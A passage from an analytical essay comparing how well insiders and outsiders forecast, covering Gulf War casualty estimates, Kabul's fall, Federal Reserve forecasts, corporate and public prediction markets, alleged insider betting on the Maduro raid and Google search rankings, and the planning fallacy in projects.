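| Early September 1990 | Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Security Council, according to U.S. News & World Report | 20,000–30,000 | Not stated |
| November 1990 | Barry Posen, political scientist | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the low case |
| December 1990 | Medical staff of US Central Command | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| December 1990 | Joshua Epstein, military analyst | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
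| 13 January 1991 | Trevor Dupuy, for the campaign he recommended | 5,759 | 1,154 |
| 15 January 1991 | John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Not stated | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Mid-February 1991 | US Army Personnel Command | 20,000 in the first five days of combat | Not stated |
| Outcome | | 615 | 148 |

Every forecast of total casualties was too high. The official figures were at least 32 times the real number, and the low ends of Posen's and Epstein's ranges were about six times and five times the real number. Only Mearsheimer's forecast was right, but he had predicted only a maximum number of deaths, and 900 deaths would also have been within it.

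The officials had good reason to aim high, because medical staff need enough beds for a bad outcome as well as the most likely one. If each missing bed does nine times as much harm as each unused bed, planners should provide enough beds to have a 90% chance of meeting demand, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. A figure chosen this way should turn out too high nine times in ten. Such figures are sensible for ordering supplies but poor as forecasts, which is how the newspapers printed them.

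Caution can't explain the whole error. American aircraft had been bombing Iraqi forces for a month by mid-February, yet the Personnel Command still expected 20,000 casualties in five days. Major Aaron Anderson found in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* that Army planners had greatly overestimated the casualties and the length of the war, and he blamed the doctrine they used to make their estimates. The Pentagon's computer models also performed poorly, which added to a debate among military researchers about whether such models had any sound basis.

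The early casualty estimates also helped change the plan they were based on. According to the Dupuy Institute, that plan was very likely a frontal attack on Kuwait by a single Army corps and Marines. Partly because the expected casualties were so high, the administration approved a flanking attack with two corps instead. The September estimate may therefore have been less wrong about the original plan than it looks, though the medical staff made its estimate of 20,000 after the plan changed.

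How accurate Dupuy was depends on which of his estimates is scored. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) lists his estimates for several possible campaigns, from 380 casualties in a ten-day air war to 16,645 in ten days of bombing followed by a 20-day frontal assault. He thought each figure was probably accurate to within 50%. The actual total of 615 fits his range for an air war without a ground attack, but the United States did attack on the ground. For the campaign he recommended, the low end of his range was at least 2,880 casualties, nearly five times the actual total. Dupuy still did far better than the Army's planners, as Anderson points out. He also expected his recommended campaign to last 30 to 42 days, and the war lasted about six weeks.

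Posen took the outside view and used casualty rates from Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. That was reasonable, but the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of what earlier mechanized attackers had suffered. Mearsheimer instead compared the quality of the two armies and concluded that the coalition would win in a week or less. He did not predict the long air campaign, but the ground war took only about 100 hours.

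After the war, newspapers singled out Mearsheimer. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) quotes him boasting, "I called this one". He deserved some credit, but he wrote two days before the war began, when he could see how large the American force had become. So many people had made forecasts that one or two were likely to come close. Most outsiders had been as gloomy as the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991) lists predictions of 10,000 to 30,000 casualties, chemical attacks and a worldwide wave of terrorism.

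### How long would Kabul hold?

In April 2021, President Joe Biden announced that the remaining American troops would leave Afghanistan. US intelligence initially estimated that the Kabul government could fall six to 12 months after the withdrawal. By 11 August, as the Taliban captured one provincial capital after another, officials had shortened the estimate to between one month and 90 days, according to *US intelligence warns Kabul could fall within one month* (Van Auken, 2021), a socialist website's article relaying a Washington Post report. The next day, ABC's *Kabul could soon fall to Taliban* (Martinez, 2021) reported a US military analysis estimating that the Taliban could isolate the city in 30 to 60 days and take it in 90. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

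These forecasts were probably sincere, because officials had made them for internal use and the administration had little to gain from a prediction that its ally would soon collapse. Officials spoke differently in public. On 3 August, the chief US negotiator, Zalmay Khalilzad, said that the United States was helping the government so that the Taliban would not expect "a cakewalk". POGO's *The Bunker*, a newsletter on defense spending, quotes this as a failed assurance, but Khalilzad was describing the purpose of American aid, and the Taliban were part of his audience.

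How wrong the last estimate was depends on its wording. "Within 90 days" was literally correct, since Kabul fell in three. But an analyst who expected the Taliban to need at least 30 days just to isolate the city was badly wrong. An analyst who on 11 August gave Kabul an even chance of lasting 60 days, with the same risk of falling on each day it still held, would have implicitly given it about a 4.5% chance of falling within four days.

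The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the agencies had long predicted a Taliban victory and questioned whether Afghan troops would fight without the Americans, but had not predicted a collapse within weeks. The timing of such collapses may be especially hard to predict. A garrison commander who expects other garrisons to surrender has good reason to surrender first, so a few defeats can change the behavior of an entire army. A published American forecast of defeat could add to the pressure to surrender.

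Outsiders could follow the Taliban's progress from public reports. The Long War Journal, which mapped control of Afghanistan's 407 districts, counted 217 under government control in November 2017 and 129 in April 2021, according to an article by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The article combined the district counts with reports from Afghan journalists and found that the Taliban had effectively surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals by early 2021.

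The maps showed that the government was losing, but not how quickly it would fall. It had lost 88 districts in 41 months, or about two a month. At that rate it would have kept some territory until 2026, so anyone who extended the trend would have done much worse than the intelligence agencies. The surrounded capitals were a better sign of danger, but the article does not use them to date the fall of Kabul. Security analysts quoted in The Washington Times (2021) said that the warnings had been there for anyone paying attention, but they said this on 11 August, when the collapse was already under way.

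### When the press repeats the government

Several news organizations, including ABC, The Washington Post and the Washington Times, published the 90-day estimate for Kabul at about the same time. DW's *US warns Kabul could fall 'within 90 days'* (2021) carried it in Germany. All of them were relaying what US officials believed, though readers could easily have thought that several newsrooms had reached the same conclusion.

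Repetition adds almost nothing to accuracy. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. For four reports with a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about 1.1. If all four reporters simply copied the same official estimate, the correlation is 1 and the four reports are worth exactly one.

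Something similar happened before the Gulf War. The U.S. News & World Report estimate reportedly came from the Pentagon's computer models. The administration declined to comment on it, but the Dupuy Institute says it became an unofficial benchmark for public debate and prompted outside analysts to make their own forecasts. As the figure spread, the columnist Jack Anderson, citing Pentagon sources, gave it as 20,000 to 30,000 killed, although the original had included the wounded.

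War reporters depend on the military for information and access. In 1962, the Kennedy administration told its officials in Vietnam to give reporters briefings and transport to battle areas, but to keep them off missions likely to produce unfavorable stories. In 1967, Johnson's staff leaked encouraging reports to friendly journalists, and U.S. News ran two articles in the same issue saying the war was turning in America's favor. Between the summer and the end of that year, the share of Americans who thought their side was making progress rose from 33% to 50%.

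Officials also shaped their estimates with the press in mind. Komer opposed a higher count of enemy troops because of what reporters would write about it. When the military publishes a low figure to get better coverage and reporters then cite it as evidence of progress, the press and the government agree even though neither has tested the claim.

Reporters can still find things out for themselves. The day after Apple's article appeared, CBS broadcast a report by Bert Quint, who had spent ten hours in the Mekong Delta with an American infantry unit that never found the enemy. He concluded that the war was a stalemate. One patrol is thin evidence, and Quint had been in Vietnam for only a few weeks, but he was there to see it. A comparison of insiders and outsiders should count a news story that repeats an intelligence estimate as an insider's forecast, and a reporter's own conclusion from public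 evidence as an outsider's.

### Scoring the commentators

Historians remember these three wars partly because prominent people misjudged them, so the wars are a poor guide to how often officials or journalists are right. Five seniors at Hamilton College, working with the public policy professor P. Gary Wyckoff, avoided that problem by scoring the predictions of the same 26 people from September 2007 to December 2008. The 26 were newspaper columnists and television talk show guests, including politicians as well as journalists.

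Only nine of them predicted better than a coin toss. Two did significantly worse, and most of the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. The students also scored everyone on how many predictions they made, how many were right or wrong, and how often they hedged. *How Accurate Is Your Pundit? (2011)*, a post on an intelligence analysis blog, reported that the economist and columnist Paul Krugman came first with 8.2. WHYY's *You can count on Ed, sorta* reported that journalists did no better than anybody else. The top nine included the politicians Ed Rendell and Chuck Schumer.

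A commentator whose record isn't statistically better than a coin flip may still have skill. Someone who is right 65% of the time needs about 45 independent predictions before the difference from 50% reaches twice its standard error. A coin flip is also a poor standard, because a pundit can beat it without special knowledge by predicting only safe victories. The period covered the 2008 presidential campaign, so many predictions probably depended on the same result, which may be why liberals scored somewhat better than conservatives.

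The students sampled both politicians, who are often political insiders, and journalists, who mostly are not, and found that the journalists were no more accurate. But the predictions concerned American politics and the economy, so the study is only indirect evidence about war reporting.

### Predicting wars from the news

Individual commentators may forecast badly even when the news as a whole contains useful information. Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, built a weekly index of international tension from a century of newspaper articles and compared it with a record of every war since 1900. The number of news items related to conflict rose dramatically before wars began. Using only information available at the time, his model could predict the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. The signals appeared more than a year before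 wars between countries and six months before civil wars.

*Saving Human Lives (2014)* reports that Chadefaux used the Google News Archive, which held more than 60 million pages. The number of articles still helped predict war after he accounted for military spending, type of government and the relative power of the countries. His predictions also had better Brier scores than those of earlier methods, so the model did more than issue frequent alarms.

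Later researchers looked at the subjects of the articles as well as their number. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used machine learning to sort newspaper text into topics and predicted conflict one and two years ahead. They found that the usual explanations for war identify the countries at risk well but do little to predict when fighting will start. Changes in news topics helped predict the timing. Coverage of conflict increases before a war, while coverage of subjects such as the economy and legal procedures declines, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *Can machine learning help policymakers detect conflict?*. The model predicted about 80% of the civil wars that began.

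A model can predict most wars and still be wrong nearly every time it gives a warning, because wars are rare. Suppose a war starts in 1% of months, and a model predicts 80% of wars but gives a false alarm in 20% of peaceful months. Over 10,000 months, it would correctly predict 80 wars and give 1,980 false alarms, so only about one warning in 26 would be right. Such a model would help a government decide which countries to watch more closely, but not whether to evacuate an embassy.

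*From Newswire to Nexus (2025)* applies the approach to ongoing wars. It uses newswire text to predict whether fighting between particular armed groups will escalate or ease in the current month and one and three months ahead. For some pairs of groups, the text seemed to signal a change earlier than the long-term trend in violence did.

These results give outsiders some support, because anyone can read a newspaper. But many of the articles report what insiders say and do, such as threats, troop movements and leaked warnings. Chadefaux compared his index with other statistical models, not with what governments believed at the time. Intelligence agencies may have known about the same wars earlier, or read the same newspapers and ignored them.

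### The wars with Iran

Nobody appears to have published a scored comparison of official and press forecasts for the wars of 2025 and 2026. The closest evidence concerns Iran. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Iran be at war with another country in the next year?* (2024) collected 1,237 forecasts from 140 people working from public sources. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, their combined forecast was 29%, for a Brier score of 0.50, twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. The question required a declaration of war or a statement by senior leaders that their country was at war, so some forecasters may have expected fighting but no such declaration or statement.

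The second test was whether the United States would strike Iran by 28 February 2026. On Polymarket, the price of "Yes" implied a 59% chance on 30 January but only 8.5% on 27 February, the day before the strike. *Whose Iran Calls Held Up?*, a review of the same event by the forecasting company Quotient, graded 557 predictions by 130 commentators, including officials, journalists and think tank analysts. It concluded that credentials did not predict success, but did not give separate results for officials and the press.

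Quotient's ranking is also a poor measure of skill, because all 557 predictions concerned a single event, which happened. Someone who predicted a strike on Iran every month would have scored well. Quotient gave extra credit to people who kept predicting a strike as the market price fell, which rewards stubbornness as well as insight. One of its better performers, Trita Parsi, had written on 14 January that war was "imminent", more than six weeks before the attack. The journalist Negar Mortazavi got a lower score partly for saying, three days before the strike, that both sides preferred diplomacy, which could have been true even though one of them attacked.

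## When does private information give insiders a clear advantage?

Anyone who had seen the orders for the US strike on Iran could presumably have forecast it better than Polymarket did the day before. Researchers can score few such cases in war, so the best evidence comes from central banking, company earnings and betting. There, insiders do best when the outcome is a decision someone has already made or a quantity they can already measure. Their lead tends to shrink or disappear when the outcome depends on the wider economy or on other people's choices, although the staff of the US central bank were an important exception for about twenty years.

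### The Federal Reserve's secret forecasts

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation and output before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for about five years, so its staff don't need to use them to reassure the public. The staff also know more than outsiders about the Fed's likely decisions, which affect inflation and output.

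Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, compared the staff's inflation and output forecasts with those of commercial forecasters. They wanted to know whether someone who already had one forecast would gain anything by seeing the other. To find out, they estimated the weights in an equation of this form:

inflation = *a* + *b* × (Fed forecast) + *c* × (commercial forecast) + error

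If *c* is zero, the commercial forecast adds nothing to the Fed's. If *b* and *c* are both well above zero, each forecast contains information that the other lacks.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a more accurate one when the two are combined. Suppose the Fed's squared errors average 1, a commercial forecaster's average 2, and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. The best weighted average gives the commercial forecast a weight of one third and has an average squared error of 0.67, lower than the Fed's alone. The commercial forecast would add nothing only if its errors consisted of the Fed's errors plus unrelated errors of its own.

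Romer and Romer found that the best combination of the Fed's forecast and a commercial one put a weight of about one on the Fed's and about zero on the commercial one, for both inflation and output. A commercial forecaster who had obtained the Fed's forecast should therefore have used it instead of their own.

This is strong evidence that the Fed's staff forecast better, but it doesn't show why. Their advantage may have come from knowing the Fed's plans, or from having a large team of economists who worked through public data more thoroughly than a bank or consultancy could. If the second explanation is right, the staff did better because of effort and expertise, and private information contributed little.

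Romer and Romer also found that commercial forecasters revised their forecasts after the Fed changed interest rates, as if the change had revealed something the Fed knew. But public news could produce the same pattern. For example, strong economic data may lead the Fed to raise rates and forecasters to raise their forecasts. Monthly forecast surveys can't easily separate the two causes.

The Fed's lead shrank after 1991, when Romer and Romer's data ended. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* examined the next ten years and found that the Fed was still more accurate than commercial forecasters only about inflation, and only at very short horizons. Both also did much worse than before relative to naive benchmark models. The Great Moderation was a long period of steady growth and low inflation. When inflation hardly changes, a forecast of no change is hard to beat, and there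 is less for private information to explain.

The Fed kept its lead in forecasting the current quarter's inflation, the forecast closest to measurement, because some of the prices that determine it are already known. Its earlier, wider lead is harder to explain this way. Knowledge of coming interest rate decisions may account for some of it, but the Fed never controlled inflation closely enough to treat it as already decided.

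Outsiders caught up in predicting the Fed's decisions as it became more open about its policy after 1994. Private forecasts of interest rates improved, but those of growth and inflation showed no similar improvement. The Fed could tell the public what it intended to do with interest rates, but it had no equally reliable knowledge of next year's inflation to share.

### Managers against stock analysts

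Company managers see orders, costs and stock levels months before investors do, so one might expect them to predict their own company's profits better than the analysts at banks and brokerages who follow it. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' and analysts' forecasts of annual earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares).

Analysts were more accurate than managers when a company's fortunes moved with broad economic factors such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own actions that outsiders would find hard to anticipate, such as when the company had unusually high inventories or was making a loss. For example, an analyst has to guess whether a company with a warehouse full of unsold goods is about to cut prices or write off the stock, but its manager already knows.

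The same two groups can produce both results. Suppose the managers' average squared error is 9 on the part of earnings that depends on the economy and 1 on the part specific to the company, while the analysts' is 4 on each. If the errors on the two parts are unrelated, the totals are 10 for the managers and 8 for the analysts. At a company half as sensitive to the economy, the economic part of each total falls to a quarter of its size, so the totals are 3.25 for the managers and 5 for the analysts. An investor who could combine the analysts' view of the economy with the managers' view of the company would have a total of 5 at the first company, which is lower than either group's.

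The timing of the forecasts also affects who is more accurate, which helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Once managers publish a forecast, analysts can read it and add whatever has happened since. An analyst who is more accurate a month later may therefore have relied partly on the managers' information. Managers also have an unusual advantage because they can influence the figure they are predicting. A company slightly short of its forecast can delay spending on advertising or repairs until the next financial year.

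Managers also reveal what they believe when they trade their own company's shares. Such trades are legal in the United States if managers report them and don't rely on important unpublished information. The economists Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser estimated in 2003 that the shares company insiders bought earned over 6% a year more than expected for their risk, while the shares they sold did not do significantly worse than expected. This makes sense because executives sell shares for many reasons, such as buying a house or spreading their risk, but usually buy more only if they expect the price to rise.

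A lead of 6% is valuable to an investor but only modest evidence of foresight. If a share's yearly return is typically 30 percentage points above or below the expected return, a share with a 6-point advantage beats expectations about 58% of the time. The law also reduces this lead by forbidding executives to trade when they know the most, such as just before a takeover.

### Prediction markets inside companies

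Some companies have tried to collect what their employees know by letting them bet on outcomes such as sales, launch dates and demand for new features. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) gives two reasons to expect poor results. Internal markets have fewer traders than public ones, and those traders often have a stake in the price. For example, an engineer may not want colleagues to see a price that implies a 20% chance that the team will finish on time.

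*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) analyzed markets at Google, Ford and "Firm X", which a 2013 draft identified as Koch Industries. The markets worked fairly well and improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts, cutting the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Because errors are squared in that measure, a 25% reduction means the typical error was about 13% smaller.

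Both sides of that comparison were insiders. Like the comparison between US intelligence reports and the analysts' own market, it shows that a market can combine private information better than an organization's usual methods do. It doesn't show whether employees would have forecast better than well-informed outsiders.

Google's employees were too optimistic. An earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that new employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades, and that the bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. A one-day rise in the share price is very weak evidence of whether a particular product will be ready by June, so at least part of the bias was probably mood. People are also often too optimistic when they forecast their own projects.

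People who sat within a few feet of each other at Google tended to make similar trades. They may have been sharing useful news or copying each other's mistakes. Either way, a price based on bets by ten neighbors reflects fewer than ten independent opinions. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that the errors shrank over time because traders with more experience and better records bet against them.

The companies nevertheless closed the markets, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment relayed by the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the record of corporate prediction markets mixed. The closures aren't evidence that the prices were wrong. At both Google and Koch, contracts paid out on average roughly what their prices implied. But an accurate forecast is little use to a company if no decision depends on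 it, and managers may not welcome a public estimate that their project will be late.

### Bets on secret military operations

Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier charged over bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, allegedly had a much larger advantage. According to the Justice Department, he had access to classified information about the operation from around 8 December 2025, because he was helping to plan it, and he began betting on 27 December. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) dates his last bet to the evening of 2 January, a few hours before US forces captured Maduro. The department's press release gives 26 January, more than three weeks after the raid, which is almost certainly an error.

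He allegedly bet that four things would happen by 31 January: US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the United States would invade, and President Trump would invoke war powers. The Justice Department names only the first two among the bets that paid out. Someone can know a military plan in detail and still not know whether Polymarket will count a raid of a few hours as an invasion.

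It is also unclear whether he knew of a decision or only of a plan. His lawyer, Mark Geragos, told the court that prosecutors would have to prove "who was in the Situation Room" and who decided to capture Maduro, according to ABC Audio's *Tentative trial date set for soldier* (2026). The difference between a plan and a decision also matters for forecasting, because armed forces prepare many operations that presidents never order.

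Van Dyke's profit doesn't show that he thought the raid was likely, because the contracts were so cheap. Even if only one such plan in five went ahead, each dollar bet at his average price of about 7.5 cents would return $2.67 on average.

The public also learned almost nothing from his bets, because the low price suggested that a raid was unlikely. Prosecutors expect the defense to argue that such trading was common among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. If it was, there was little sign of it in the prices.

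Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. On 26 October 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case, and his trial was due to begin on 7 December. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that this was the first time the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets, had brought insider trading charges over event contracts.

The evidence about the Iran strike is weaker. Several accounts made a total of about $1.2 million by betting on the date only hours before the first bombs fell, according to an AFP report carried in Digi24's *Un militar este judecat la New York pentru pariuri ilegale*. The size and timing of the bets are suspicious but don't identify anyone with access to the plans. When many people bet on many possible dates, some will pick the right one by luck, and journalists will notice those accounts first.

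### Search rankings and product launches

Each December, Google publishes a list of the year's top trending searches, and Polymarket offered contracts on which people would lead it. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, looked up the confidential rankings and made more than $1.2 million by betting on them.

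Spagnuolo's alleged bets followed the data closely. According to the complaint, as reported in CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket Profit*, he looked at the rankings on 15 October 2025 and bet the next day that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would finish first. On 27 November he looked again and found that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, whose chance the market put at almost zero. Google published the list on 4 December with d4vd in first place.

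The October bet was a mistake, even though it rested on the best data available. Spagnuolo could see who was leading, but more than two months of the year remained. A running count is a reliable forecast only when too little time is left for it to change much, or when the insider also knows how quickly it tends to change. Spagnuolo's real advantage over the public was that he could check the count again in November, when less of the year remained.

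The Next Web (2026) reports that he also bet nearly $1 million against Bianca Censori, the wife of the rapper Kanye West, and more than $600,000 against Pope Leo XIV. He risked about $2.75 million in total, so his profit was about 44% of his stake. Van Dyke's alleged profit was more than twelve times his own stake. The difference is weak evidence of which man knew more, because a bet pays best when private information contradicts the market price, and a trader who correctly bets against an unlikely winner earns only a small return.

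Google told the Associated Press (2026) that the tool Spagnuolo used was open to all its employees. Thousands of people with no special knowledge of forecasting or popular music could therefore have beaten the market by using it. The case is good evidence that access is valuable, but it doesn't show how good the judgment of Google's staff is.

Insiders are also suspected of betting on the release dates of AI products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of the video generator Sora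 and the language model GPT-5.

In the largest reported cluster, 13 new accounts staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced the launch of its web browser, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet smaller sums that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

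None of this is as well documented as the Google case. Unusual Whales judged accounts by signs such as their age, trading history and size of bet, and an outsider who opens a new account to act on a rumor can look just like an employee. Still, an insider should forecast a launch date better than an outsider. Once a company has scheduled an announcement for Thursday, an employee who has seen the calendar can predict the date without judging whether the product is good. The same employee would have had a much smaller advantage six months earlier, when the date still depended on unfinished work.

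### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Hanson, a longtime advocate of prediction markets, has argued that trading by insiders makes prices more accurate. He reasons that a market exists to produce a good forecast, so the people with the best information should have a reason to contribute it. An insider who knows that an event priced at 7% is nearly certain will buy until the contract is no longer underpriced. This moves the price closer to the true probability, and everyone else can see that price for free.

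How much the public gains depends on how far the price moves, and insiders have good reason to keep it from moving. A trader who buys quietly gets more contracts at the low price and attracts less attention. In the Maduro case, the price never gave a useful warning. If Spagnuolo's bets had moved the market all the way, the public would have learned a week early which singer had topped a search ranking, but that information is worth very little.

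When inside information is valuable, publishing it may do serious harm. A market can't inform the public about a secret operation without also informing its target. If the market's probability of a US raid had risen to 70% on 2 January, both newspapers and Maduro's guards would have learned something important. This seems the strongest objection to letting soldiers and officials trade, and it applies even if no one loses money.

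Other traders do lose money, however, and they may stop trading as a result. Suppose that public evidence gives an event a 10% chance and a dealer sells contracts that pay $1 if it happens. With no insiders in the market, the dealer can charge 10 cents. Now suppose that one trader in ten knows the outcome and the rest buy or sell at random. Each purchase is then a sign that the event will happen, and by Bayes' rule the chance, given a purchase, is

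(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.12

The dealer has to charge 12 cents to break even. If half the traders are insiders, the figure is 25 cents.

The example supports both sides of the dispute. The price responds more strongly to each trade when there are more insiders, as we would expect from Hanson's argument. But an outsider has to pay 25 cents for a contract worth 10 cents on the public evidence. If enough outsiders leave, insiders have nobody to trade with, and the market stops producing forecasts. A sponsor can prevent this by subsidizing an automated market maker and accepting the losses, but a commercial exchange that depends on willing gamblers has less reason to do so.

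Insiders may also be able to change the outcome. A soldier who has bet that a raid will happen has a financial reason to want it to go ahead, whatever the risks, and a candidate who has bet on their own defeat can lose on purpose. In April 2026 Kalshi banned three political candidates who had bet on their own races, according to CryptoPotato. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to bar people from trading on events they can influence or may have confidential information about, the Associated Press reported.

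The American courts have mostly discussed who owns the information. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge in Van Dyke's case, Margaret Garnett, accepted that confidential military information can count as government property. She left for trial the question of whether his contracts were "swaps", a type of financial contract covered by commodity trading law. His lawyers had argued that he was gambling and had defrauded nobody. Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that one of them, Zach Intrater, asked whom Van Dyke would pay restitution to. The obvious candidates are the people who sold him the contracts, but many of them had offered to sell to anyone at that price and might have lost the same money to somebody else.

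Most of these objections are weak when the owner of the information runs the market. Google invited employees to use what they knew when trading in its internal markets, wanted the resulting forecasts, and could keep the prices from competitors. Hanson's argument is strongest in such markets. But the employees who traded were mostly forecasting unfinished work, and they were too optimistic despite their private information.

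## How well do people forecast the projects they are working on?

Like Google's employees, people who forecast their own unfinished work are typically optimistic. They know the plan and the staff better than anyone else, yet they usually finish later and spend more than they expect. Outsiders tend to be more pessimistic, but this makes them more accurate only if the project is heading for a long delay or a large overrun. Insiders may believe their optimistic forecasts, or they may be understating the cost to get a project approved, and these two problems need different remedies.

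### Students and their deadlines

Kahneman's textbook team exhibited the planning fallacy, and later experiments found that people working alone also underestimate how long their projects will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would submit their final-year theses. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days. The 33 who finished during the study took 55.5 days on average, and the other four still hadn't submitted two semesters later. About 30% finished by the time they had guessed. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by then.

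The students' forecasts were still informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew the usual delay could have corrected the forecasts fairly well by multiplying each by about 1.6.

The students seem to have believed their forecasts, rather than exaggerating to look diligent. Buehler and his coauthors tested this by asking 104 other students about tasks they meant to finish within a week, and telling some of them that the study would check their accuracy. Those students had little reason to exaggerate, but they were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic task on time, but only 37% did.

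A third group thought aloud while predicting. About 71% of their remarks were about how they would do the work, 3% were about possible problems and 7% were about past experience. This focus on the plan for the task is called the inside view. In a fourth experiment, students had one or two weeks to do a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who first recalled how close to their deadlines they usually finished were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to write a plausible story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. These students' forecasts were too late about as often as they were too early, but the typical error was no smaller, at 1.9 days compared with 1.8 for students who got no prompting.

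### More pessimistic, but not more accurate

In the last experiment, 123 observers predicted when 41 of these students would finish the computer assignment. Each observer saw one student's deadline and forecast. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw how early the student had usually finished past assignments, and some saw both.

| | Students doing the work | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
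| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Bias | 1.3 days too early | 1.7 days too late |
| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |

The students' forecasts were too optimistic, and the observers' were too pessimistic by a slightly larger margin. The difference in the size of the errors was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that either group forecast more accurately.

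Almost half the observers mentioned the students' past record, compared with 2% of the students, but that record was misleading. The students remembered finishing such work about a day before the deadline. They finished this assignment nearly three days early if they had a week and about five days early if they had two. The observers' pessimism might have been more accurate for the theses, which ran three weeks late, but Buehler and colleagues did not ask observers about those.

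The observers were also not fully independent, since they had seen the students' forecasts. But combining the two groups' forecasts would have helped, since the midpoint between their averages is 7.0 days, which is almost exactly right.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, developed it from the work of Kahneman and Tversky. A case study submitted to REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, describes it as replacing the judgments of a project's promoters with data on similar projects.

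Suppose a city estimates that a new tram line will cost $200 million. A forecaster first collects records of similar lines that other cities have finished. In this invented example, there are ten lines, and their final costs differed from the original estimates by −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 70% and 160%.

The forecaster then chooses a budget according to how much risk the city will accept. The median overrun is 17.5%, so a budget of $235 million has about an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten lines overran by 45% or less, so $290 million should be enough about 80% of the time. The average overrun is 35%, which gives a budget of $270 million. A government that builds many lines should use the average, because it wants its total budget to match its total costs.

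The last step is to adjust for anything that makes this line different, such as an unusually thorough survey of the ground. The project's managers know most about such differences, but they can also nearly always think of a reason why their project will go better than the others. A cautious forecaster would therefore want evidence that the same feature had reduced overruns on earlier projects.

The line that overran by 160% contributes 16 of the 35 percentage points in the average overrun. Without it, the average is 21%. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* against removing such outliers. They say overruns have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, so a forecaster who discards them as flukes will budget too little.

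### Did the promoters lie?

The best-known data on cost overruns come from a 2002 study of 258 transport projects by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. About nine in ten projects cost more than their promoters had estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail and 20% for roads. The researchers concluded that lying was the best explanation for the pattern, which honest error could not account for.

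Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the study in 2018. In an article by the trade publication TransportXtra, they compare its findings to "fake news". They object that the sample is unrepresentative, that the starting point for measuring overruns is ambiguous, and that no evidence supports deception or delusion as the main cause of overruns. They accept that overruns are a common problem.

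The size of an overrun depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose a government approves a road at $200 million, signs contracts at $230 million and pays $276 million. The overrun is 38% measured from the approved budget but only 20% measured from the contract price. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the time of the decision to build, while the critics prefer the contract price. The contract price is better for judging contractors, but the earlier budget is the right starting point for judging forecasts, because a government can't base its decision on an estimate that doesn't exist yet.

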